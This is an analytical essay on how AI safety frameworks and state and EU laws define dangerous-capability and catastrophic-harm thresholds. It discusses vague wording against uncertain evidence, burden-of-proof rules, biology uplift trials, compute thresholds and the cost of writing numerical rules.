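A drafter can move the borderline region by choosing a different word. Suppose she expects models with uplifts of 1.2, 1.8, 2.5, 3 and 5. If she writes "significant", with admissible cutoffs from 1.5 to 4, three of the five are borderline. If she writes "noticeable", with cutoffs from 1.1 to 1.4, only the model at 1.2 is borderline. The other four clearly need safeguards, including the one at 1.8, which many people would consider safe to release without them. If she writes "overwhelming", with cutoffs from 10 to 30, none of the five is borderline and none gets safeguards. Disputes will begin when models reach an uplift of 10, and by then the developer will have released several dangerous ones.

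She can also narrow the borderline region by replacing "significant" with a phrase such as "at least roughly double". Its admissible cutoffs might run from 1.9 to 2.1, which would make all five models clear cases. But she has to choose the figure from a range in which the ordinary meaning of "significant" favors no particular value. She should justify her choice by comparing the harm of imposing unnecessary safeguards with the harm of omitting necessary ones, and people who weigh those harms differently will object.

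Narrowing has more drawbacks when there are several dimensions. A threshold that covers only models that double the chance of success excludes model B, however many people it speeds up. The drafter can add "or halve the time needed" to include B. But a model that multiplies both the chance and the speed by 1.8 meets neither test, although it may be more dangerous than a model that doubles one and leaves the other unchanged. She could use a weighted score instead, but she would have to decide in advance how much a month of police time is worth compared with an extra attack.

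OpenAI could narrow the Critical threshold in the same way, by replacing "many" with a number and classifying targets as hardened before each test. It could also define "novel" by its own examples, so that any complete attack on a hardened target qualifies if it uses a previously unknown flaw. The second condition would then have been much easier to apply in July, but it would also cover routine attacks that include one minor new flaw. OpenAI halts development by default at the Critical level, so a definition that broad could stop work on models that pose no new kind of threat.

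## Uncertain evidence mistaken for unclear wording

Suppose a drafter replaces "significant uplift" with an exact figure: developers must add safeguards to any model that multiplies a novice's chance of success by at least 1.5. She also specifies the baseline, the users and every other condition that could change the result. Anyone who knows a model's uplift can now tell whether it needs safeguards, but the case stays undecided if nobody knows the uplift.

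The developer needs either a better test or a rule about the burden of proof, which settles what to do while nobody knows which side of the threshold the model is on. Redrafting the threshold won't help, because the developer would know no more about which side of a new figure the model is on. A burden-of-proof rule does add words to the framework, but it doesn't change what counts as crossing the threshold.

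### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind of uplift. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

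The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that the AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

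A cutoff of 1.5 is well inside that interval. The researchers put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. A lognormal curve that closely fits both this figure and the interval gives about a 40% chance that the true uplift is at least 1.5. The models therefore probably fall short of the cutoff, but this is far from certain.

Choosing another of the trial's measures would not help either. The raw success rates on the core tasks give a ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the pooled analysis gives 1.32 for the same tasks (interval 0.69 to 2.35). All three intervals include 1.5.

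A vague threshold would add a second doubt. In the earlier invented example, the admissible cutoffs for "significant" ranged from 1.5 to 4. With those cutoffs, the trial's estimate for a typical task implies about a 60% chance that the uplift is determinately not significant and about a 40% chance that it is borderline. More data could show which it is, and the vagueness of "significant" would matter only if the uplift turned out to be borderline.

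Narrowing the interval would take a much larger trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1.5-fold rise from no rise.

Finer measurement takes fewer resources. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. Counting only the people who finish misses this partial progress. However, someone would still have to work out how much partial progress increases the danger.

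The trial also lagged behind model releases. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during its eight weeks, and the results came out six months after it ended. The researchers warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### What Anthropic meant by "ambiguous"

On 24 February 2026, six days after the date on that paper, Anthropic explained why it was restructuring its Responsible Scaling Policy. One reason was that "pre-set capability levels" had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". To a linguist, "ambiguous" would mean that the levels had two or more distinct readings.

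Anthropic's explanation is about evidence instead. Some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but the company was very uncertain whether they had passed them, and the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to give "dispositive answers". In biology, for example, it describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results "remain ambiguous", especially because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. A precise threshold, such as an uplift of exactly 1.5, would not remove any of these difficulties.

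Wording may also have been a problem. Anthropic calls the levels themselves "ambiguous", as well as the trial results, and its threshold for biological weapons contains the vague phrase "significantly help", so better tests might have shown that a model was a borderline case. But Anthropic gives no example of two people who agreed about what a model could do and still disagreed about whether it had passed the threshold, so the passage is good evidence that Anthropic lacked decisive tests but only weak evidence that its thresholds were badly worded.

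Someone who took Anthropic's word "ambiguous" literally might try to solve the problem by rewriting the levels, but that can make the evidence harder to use. The 2026 version of the biological threshold no longer names a baseline, so even after a trial with a decisive result, people would still argue about whether the control group had the right tools.

### Tests that can rule out a capability but not confirm it

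Developers seldom test for a dangerous capability directly. OpenAI starts with automated proxy evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached the real threshold. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The final determination rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An indicative threshold can be precise even though nobody is sure what a score above it proves about the model's capabilities.

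OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the same three skills. It then assessed the cybersecurity capability of GPT-5.3-Codex with three proxy evaluations, one for each skill.

| Evaluation | Skill | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex | Isolated skills and pre-scripted attacks |
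| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 90%, against 87% | Web applications only |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks on a simulated network | 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 | No hardened targets, and less clutter than a real network |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI described excelling on them as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. If passing is necessary, a model that fails any of the tests does not have High capability, which is how OpenAI ruled out GPT-5.2-Codex, which was not consistent enough. But when a model passes all three, OpenAI can conclude from these tests alone only that it cannot rule High capability out.

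Other evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it succeeded on average 86% of the time in simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage scenarios.

The High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and "hardened" is vague. But the obstacle to a firm finding was missing evidence. None of the simulated networks had the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, so even with a sharper definition of "hardened", OpenAI would not have known how the model would perform against one.

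OpenAI decided to treat the model as High. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need". According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it wasn't sure a model required one.

OpenAI's framework gives three examples of what its Safety Advisory Group can decide after reviewing test results: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or more research is needed. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include treating a model as High because nobody can rule out that it is. An explicit rule for such cases would make it harder for OpenAI to be cautious about one capability and not another, as it was with cybersecurity and long-range autonomy.

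### From "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra

Better evidence can settle whether a model meets a threshold without any change to the threshold's wording, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. In August 2026, when OpenAI had only preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it still wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet it, and listed the same two conditions as in the first announcement in almost identical words.

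By September, OpenAI had tests that came closer to what the threshold describes. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. But the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, and OpenAI worried that the score reflected contamination, meaning that Astra had seen the test's answers in training. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, which used previously unknown flaws, came from separate assessments led by experts.

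Based on these results, OpenAI judged that Astra was capable enough to meet the threshold, even though "many" and "hardened" were still as vague as before. It made no comparable announcement about GPT-5.3-Codex, its first High model in cybersecurity. In September, seven months after releasing that model, OpenAI still referred to it as one that it had "treated as" High.

### "Treat as crossed unless ruled out"

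Both companies in effect put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. The opposite rule would treat a model as below the threshold until someone showed that it was above. The next table applies both rules to the trial's estimate for a typical task. A crossing counts as ruled out if its probability is below 2.5%, and as shown if it is above 97.5%. The probabilities come from the same rough curve as before.

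| Exact cutoff | Chance that the uplift reaches it | Crossed unless ruled out | Not crossed unless shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 40% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 2 | About 13% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 3 | Under 1% | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The rules disagree when the evidence is inconclusive. Each produces a result at every cutoff, but neither adds to what anyone knows about the models. The results also depend on the standard of proof. If a developer treated any probability below 15% as ruled out, the precautionary rule would clear the models at a cutoff of 2. A phrase like "cannot rule out" is incomplete unless the developer says how small a chance it will ignore. OpenAI gave no figure in its August announcement.

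The best argument for the precautionary rule is that the developer controls the testing. If a model counted as safe until someone proved otherwise, a developer could avoid its duties by running no tests, or only weak ones. Under the precautionary rule, the developer has to produce evidence before it can go without safeguards. OpenAI applies the same principle on a small scale in its biology tests. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

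The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests a more exact method. Because tests show only the least a model can do, a developer can add a safety buffer to the model's score, based on a conservative estimate of what better testing would reveal. With an indicative threshold of 80 and a buffer of 10, a model that scored 72 would count as having crossed the threshold. But choosing the buffer is difficult, and the same difficulty led Anthropic to drop its sixfold safety margin.

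#### False alarms

Suppose that 10 models out of 100 have crossed a threshold. The available tests rule out a crossing for 60 of the 90 that have not, and for none of the 10 that have. The precautionary rule then requires safeguards for the remaining 40 models, 30 of which don't need them. Suppose also that deeper studies can prove a crossing for only 4 of the 10. The opposite rule, which requires safeguards only when a crossing is proven, then causes no false alarms but leaves 6 dangerous models without safeguards.

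The precautionary rule covers 36 more models than its opposite, and 6 of those need the safeguards. If safeguards always work, the extra cost is worthwhile when the expected harm from one unprotected dangerous model is more than six times the cost of protecting a model. If one such model in a thousand led to a catastrophe costing $200 billion, the expected harm would be $200 million per model, and the precautionary rule would be worthwhile if safeguards cost less than about $33 million each. All these figures are invented. Precaution can thus be sensible even when most of the alarms are false, as long as the safeguards don't cost too much relative to the harm they prevent.

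Users bear some of the burden when a developer wrongly treats a model as having reached a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop it, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI had positive evidence about Astra, but if a model were wrongly classified, users would face similar interruptions for no benefit. The burden is also greater at higher thresholds, since wrongly treating a model as High means unnecessary safeguards, while wrongly treating one as Critical could halt its development.

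False alarms become more common as models get too capable for the tests. Once every new model passes, the tests can't rule out danger in any of them, and the precautionary rule applies to them all. This has largely happened with Anthropic's quick tests in biology. In cybersecurity, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. By December, OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level. This may be good preparation, particularly if the company can reuse existing safeguards. But the threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and only harder tests could make it do so again.

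The rule does not always lead to extra safeguards. OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model did no better than its predecessors on the relevant tests.

#### Weak evidence for anyone else

A developer can act on a finding of "cannot rule out", but the finding does little to persuade others. In the example of 100 models, the chance that any given model has crossed the threshold is 10% before testing. If the tests fail to rule it out, the chance rises to 25%, because 10 of the 40 models not ruled out have crossed. That may be enough to justify safeguards at one company, but a government reluctant to restrict a whole industry can reply that the model is probably harmless.

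Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its internal uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Such a case probably becomes weaker still if a developer announces several times that it can't rule out a danger and no disaster follows, because outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there.

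One solution is to require different amounts of evidence for different duties. A developer could add safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a threshold crossing, and keep looking for stronger evidence before it asks others to act. OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra, tightening its controls before it was sure. Its framework would be clearer if it specified which duties begin at each stage, and especially when the duty to halt development begins.

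### If vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance

Epistemicists would object to any deep distinction between uncertain evidence and vague wording. In their view, "significant" has a hidden cutoff, and someone who hesitates over whether an uplift of 2.5 is significant is ignorant of a fact, much like an evaluator who has not run the right test. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of this view.

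Williamson explains the ignorance by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who looks at a full stadium and guesses that it holds 20,000 people may be right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have made the same guess if there had been 20,001. He thinks something similar is true of words. The cutoff for "significant" depends on how people use the word, and if they had used it very slightly differently, the cutoff would have been slightly different too, and nobody could have noticed. A person who believes that the cutoff is 2.37 could therefore be right only by luck.

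Many philosophers do not believe that ordinary usage could fix such an exact line. Even if Williamson is right, ignorance about the model is still different in practice from ignorance about the word. A trial with a million novices could measure a model's uplift almost exactly, but it would not show where the cutoff for "significant" lies. An epistemicist can therefore use the same test of whether two people could know every fact about a model and still disagree over the verdict.

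Practical limits make some facts about models equally hard to discover. Evaluators can't ethically ask novices to build a real pathogen, for instance, so they may always have to rely on proxies. A drafter can make the old cutoff for "significant" irrelevant by replacing the word with "at least 1.5 times", but rewording the framework doesn't change a model's actual uplift.

Epistemicism changes the justification for a burden-of-proof rule in borderline cases. An epistemicist can apply the precautionary rule directly. The developer can't know that an uplift of 2.5 is below the hidden cutoff, so it should add safeguards. A supervaluationist thinks there is no hidden cutoff, but can get the same result by requiring safeguards unless the uplift is determinately not significant. In the earlier example, both would require safeguards from an uplift of about 1.5 upwards. An epistemicist would add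 that a developer who declares 2.5 insignificant may have made a factual mistake, though nobody could prove it.

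## Numbers and formal definitions as a remedy

A drafter can make a vague word more precise by replacing it with a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in 2023, defined a catastrophic risk partly as one that could lead to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". By April 2025 OpenAI was using the term "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of "thousands of people". Since 300 deaths could arguably count as "many" but not as "thousands", the new wording is narrower as well as more precise. A reader who only wanted more precision might object to the change in what it covers.

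### Figures for severe harm

Both versions set the financial alternative to deaths and injuries at "hundreds of billions of dollars". In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses the much lower figures of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

Those figures come from SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Legislature has since adopted the same definition in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

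| Document | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | "Many individuals" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | None |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Material contribution by the model; a single incident |
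| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Material contribution by the developer's work; an incident involving one of three listed kinds of conduct |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No figure | No figure | Harms such as existential threats |

OpenAI's two current documents define catastrophic risk with very different thresholds. If "thousands" starts at about 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at about $200 billion, the 2025 definition requires roughly 40 times as many victims as the 2026 one, or 200 times as much financial damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two definitions may differ.

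The capability thresholds in the two documents barely differ, though. In both, a model reaches the relevant level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating "known biological or chemical threats". The figures in the definition of harm affect the verdict only if evaluators use that definition to decide which threats count. In that case, a model that helps novices make a chemical weapon able to kill a hundred people could reach the level in the 2026 document but not in the 2025 one. OpenAI describes its 2026 tiers for cyberattacks as "measurable thresholds" and writes that its tiers for weapons quantify capabilities, but the only figure in the tier descriptions is the baseline year, 2021.

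Anthropic has chosen not to define "catastrophic risk" with a figure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. This lets the company consider harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as a coup. But two people could know everything about a coup and still disagree about whether it had destabilised global systems.

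### What the statutory figures leave open

"More than fifty people" has no borderline cases worth worrying about, but several words around it do. New York's act doesn't define "serious injury", and neither does OpenAI define "grave injury". If a gas leak kills 30 people and leaves 40 with breathing trouble for a month, the count may depend on whether a month of breathing trouble is serious. (It may also depend on whether deaths and injuries count together, which is the ambiguity in the sentence's grammar.)

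The act is more careful about money. It defines property as "tangible or intangible" and excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a fall of several billion dollars in a company's share price after a cyberattack doesn't count. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" has no such exclusion. Even with a dollar figure, it could still be legally unclear whether the act's definition of property covers a billion dollars in sales that a factory loses because its computers are down for a month.

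The statutes also specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". Suppose one model has a 1 in 5 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 45 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to one that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is 9 for the first model and 10 for the second. The first does not qualify because 45 deaths are too few. The second qualifies only if a 1 in 1,000 chance is material, and the act gives no figure for that. Putting a number on one dimension of a risk may therefore leave another dimension vague.

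"Materially contribute" raises a further difficulty. Imagine that a terrorist group could have killed 40 people without AI, and that a model's advice raises the toll to 60. One can argue that the model contributed to an attack that killed 60 people, which meets the threshold, or that it contributed to only 20 deaths, which doesn't. Lawyers have long dealt with such questions of causation, and a court might prefer the first answer because the model helped with the whole attack. But no choice of number would settle the matter, because the disagreement is about which deaths to attribute to the model.

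One exclusion in New York's act helps with attribution by setting a baseline. A catastrophic risk does not include a risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI system). A developer can therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook that gives the same instructions, but not by pointing to a rival chatbot. "Substantially similar" is vague, because a model may gather public facts from thirty papers, put them in order and correct their mistakes, producing instructions that were not public.

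Exact figures and formal definitions can also lose their precision when people summarise them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold as "50 or more people" and "at least $1 billion", but the law requires more than 50 people and more than one billion dollars. That difference matters only at exactly 50 people or exactly one billion dollars. More seriously, the summary lists evading a developer's control as a separate catastrophic risk, whereas under the statute evading control counts only if the incident could cause the specified harm.

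### Computing power

Some laws set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California and New York apply their rules to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. The presumption brings the model under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

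The computing power used to train a model is easier to determine than most other facts about it, because the developer knows roughly how many chips it used and for how long. The developer can also know roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can test the model. New York's definition of a developer, for example, covers anyone who "intends to use" enough computing power.

Such a threshold still has to specify which operations count. New York's act includes later fine-tuning (further training on more specialised material) and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the line by dividing training into stages. But the act doesn't mention the operations used to train another model whose answers serve as training material. A small model that learns from a large one's answers can acquire some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. The act is underspecified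 here because the reader has to decide whether any of the larger model's computing power belongs in the total, and a numerical limit doesn't settle that.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the Act's training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations stays fixed until regulators amend it. The threshold makes it easier to decide which developers to regulate first, but not to determine whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon.

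Legislators can combine several figures. As originally passed, New York's act also required that the computing power cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act drops this test but applies its heavier duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company from splitting itself up to stay below the threshold. However, a start-up that grows from $100 million in revenue one year to $5 billion the next won't become a "large" developer until the year after that, because the test uses the preceding year's revenue.

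### Measuring the speed of AI progress

OpenAI's Critical test for self-improvement gives a number but leaves the baseline unclear. The test is a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of equivalent progress in 2024, with "just 4 weeks" as an example. To apply it, evaluators need to know how long the equivalent progress took. That depends on which dates they use, because OpenAI announced and released its example models, o1 and o3, in stages. It released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December, then announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025.

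| Interval | Length | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of o1 to announcement of o3 | 99 days | 20 days |
| Release of full o1 to release of o3 | 132 days | 26 days |
| Preview of o1 to release of o3 | 216 days | 43 days |

The example of four weeks fits the second row best, although that interval runs well into 2025. A later generation that took 35 days would meet the threshold on the third measurement but miss it on the other two. OpenAI could remove the problem by writing "in 28 days or less", though it would still need to define a generation.

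The acceleration must also last "sustainably for several months", so evaluators can confirm a crossing only after months of fast progress. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could give earlier warning but is much vaguer. Numbers based on observed results are easier to check than predictions, but a common problem is that the check may come too late to prevent what the threshold was meant to prevent.

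Anthropic takes more trouble to define its measure for AI research, which requires double the normal rate of progress. Progress here multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that a year's progress amounts to a ninefold increase in effective scale. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives

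9 × 9 = 81.

Someone who simply doubled the ninefold increase would get an 18-fold increase, but on Anthropic's definition that is only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3. The one-line worked example rules out this reading, which many careful people might have chosen.

An example also helps to show how demanding the threshold is. Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold a year and AI tools double the rate of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year. Combined progress is then 27-fold a year, or one and a half times the normal rate, which isn't enough. Unless hardware growth also speeds up, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their usual rate, to meet the threshold.

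The arithmetic doesn't show why progress sped up, but Anthropic requires that it be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research rather than to factors such as more staff or more chips. Suppose a developer buys far more chips, so that hardware grows ninefold, and AI tools raise algorithmic progress to ninefold as well, for a total of 81. Half of the acceleration came from the chips, and it is unclear whether the half that came from AI tools is substantial. Because the attribution only has to be "plausible", a developer that took the clause seriously would probably have to treat this case as crossing the threshold.

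Anthropic doesn't name an index of AI capabilities either, and its example measures effective scale, which is an input to capabilities. It has revised this threshold twice since February 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The earlier wording still helped, because it was exact enough for people to describe precisely the case that each revision addressed. If the threshold had said only "dramatic acceleration", they might never have noticed that they disagreed about whether a constant rate of progress counts.

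### Numbers from tests

Developers also set numerical thresholds for evaluation results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did this for a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. A fivefold uplift, or a score of 80% with the model's help, might mean significant additional risk. An uplift of no more than 2.8 times, or a score below 50%, would mean minimal additional risk. People without a model averaged 25%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

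The uplift fell in the region of minimal risk, but the score of 63% did not. The two measures can give different results because uplift is a ratio that depends on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 12%, the same assisted score would have been an uplift of more than five. Anthropic did not treat the lower cutoff as decisive, and released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. That was sensible because the groups had about ten people each and each average had an error margin of 13 points. But it also means that Anthropic still had to use judgment to interpret the figures.

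xAI has used scores as conditions for deployment. Besides its limit on lying in the MASK benchmark, its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 called for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries about dangerous subjects. These figures test whether safeguards work, so a model can pass however much it knows about weapons.

A rate depends on which questions are asked. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 1,000 restricted queries, or 8%, and so fails. The developer then adds 1,000 crude queries that the model always refuses. It now answers 80 out of 2,000, or 4%, and passes, although it is no safer. To prevent this, the framework would need to specify the questions or let someone other than the developer choose them. Specifying the questions wouldn't have helped when xAI exempted a coding model from its limit on lying, because the problem was which models the limit covered.

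OpenAI's latest idea is to use a measure common to the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, proposes shared standards for deciding when developers may build more capable systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. If a passage has N pieces and the model gave the i-th piece probability pᵢ before seeing it, then

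perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means better prediction. Developers could calculate it with few resources and without asking anyone to attempt anything dangerous.

OpenAI did not propose a perplexity cutoff, and a cutoff alone wouldn't be enough. Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into pieces, and models do this differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability, e⁻¹⁶⁰, to a whole passage, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 80. Their perplexities are about 5.0 and 7.4, although they predicted the passage equally well. A shared threshold would have to specify the unit of text and the test passages, which would have to be kept secret so that nobody trained on them. Even then, training a model to use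 tools can make it much more dangerous without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's suggestion to use perplexity alongside other evaluations is therefore important.

### When a number is worth its cost

Establishing numbers takes work that may not be worth doing. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic treatment of this question, distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour, whereas a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, leaves a court to decide after the driver has acted.

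A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to gather information and make choices for cases that may never occur. A standard usually takes more work to follow and apply, because people have to predict what a court will decide, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court has to work out the answer. Kaplow concludes that rules make more sense for conduct that occurs often in similar forms, because lawmakers can then investigate once for many cases. For rare and varied conduct, it takes less work to let courts decide cases as they arise.

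A simple formula captures the main comparison. If a rule costs R to write and r each time someone uses it, and a standard costs S and s, the rule is cheaper over n uses when

R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that justifying an exact uplift figure costs $10 million in research and drafting a threshold with the word "significant" costs $1 million. Each decision then costs $200,000 with the figure and $800,000 with the vague word, mostly in experts' time. The figure costs $9 million more up front but saves $600,000 per decision, so it becomes cheaper overall only after more than 15 decisions. If developers face six decisions a year and the figure becomes obsolete after two years, it will serve only 12, and the vague word would have been cheaper.

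Numbers are more worth the effort for some thresholds than for others. Every developer has to find out whether a law applies to it, and a threshold based on computing power lets it do so easily. Few models will ever come close to automating all AI research, and each may do so in its own way, so it makes less sense to spend years perfecting a figure for that threshold.

Kaplow also considers how well people comply. When a rule is easy to understand, more people learn what it requires and act on it before they cause harm. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risks, where a correct judgment after the event does little good. In his analysis, a court normally decides what a standard means, whereas a developer usually interprets its own safety framework. A vague word then does the developer little harm, because it can decide the case in its own favour and outsiders bear the consequences.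 The case for a number is therefore stronger than a comparison of drafting and legal expenses would suggest.

### Objections to sharp lines

Sharp lines are arbitrary in one sense, as critics often say, because nothing important changes between the fiftieth death and the fifty-first. But a legislature that wants its law to cover large attacks and exclude ordinary accidents can defend a figure somewhere in the tens or low hundreds, and must then pick one. Choosing the same figure as another state also has value. Fifty may be no better than 100 as a measure of catastrophe, but by moving from 100 people to California's figure of 50, New York spared developers from having to apply two slightly different definitions.

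The more serious complaint is that numerical thresholds misclassify some cases. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes a large but harmless model and excludes a smaller one trained to find software flaws. Kaplow points out that such errors arise because a rule is simple, not because it is set in advance. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like, with separate thresholds for different kinds of models, though each detail adds work.

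The European AI Act deals with such errors by making its threshold a rebuttable presumption. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks. Most developers therefore know where they stand, and the Commission has to use its judgment only in unusual cases. In those cases it applies the vague standard that the number was meant to avoid, but whether the model exceeds the threshold still determines who must produce the evidence.

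Developers may also tailor their work to a numerical threshold. One could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or train a model on material that resembles a particular test. The threshold has worked if a company avoids a duty by building a less dangerous model, but it fails if the company lowers the figure without reducing the danger, as in the example of the extra queries. Drafters can discourage such evasion by choosing measures that are difficult to manipulate, keeping test questions secret, and requiring more than one kind of evidence. They can also address some evasions in the definition itself, as New York does with its rules about affiliates and later training.

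Readers may also take a published figure as permission to cause any smaller harm. OpenAI anticipates this by explaining that its safeguards address many harms below its definition of severe harm, and that it set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". A framework needs a statement like this because an engineer might otherwise conclude that preventing 900 deaths is not her responsibility.

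Finally, a fixed compute threshold can come to cover too many models but too few of the dangerous ones as technology improves. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and soon after that with less than even the European figure. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer remarkable.

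Vague wording stays applicable longer, since people can apply "the most advanced models" to whatever is most advanced at the time. But frameworks written in ordinary language also go out of date. According to Constantin, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The usual response to outdated thresholds is to schedule revisions. Under New York's act, the responsible state office must report every year from 2028 and include any updates it recommends, though only the legislature can change the figures. Large developers must review their own frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The European Commission has more freedom, because the AI Act lets it amend the computing threshold through secondary legislation as algorithms and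 hardware improve.

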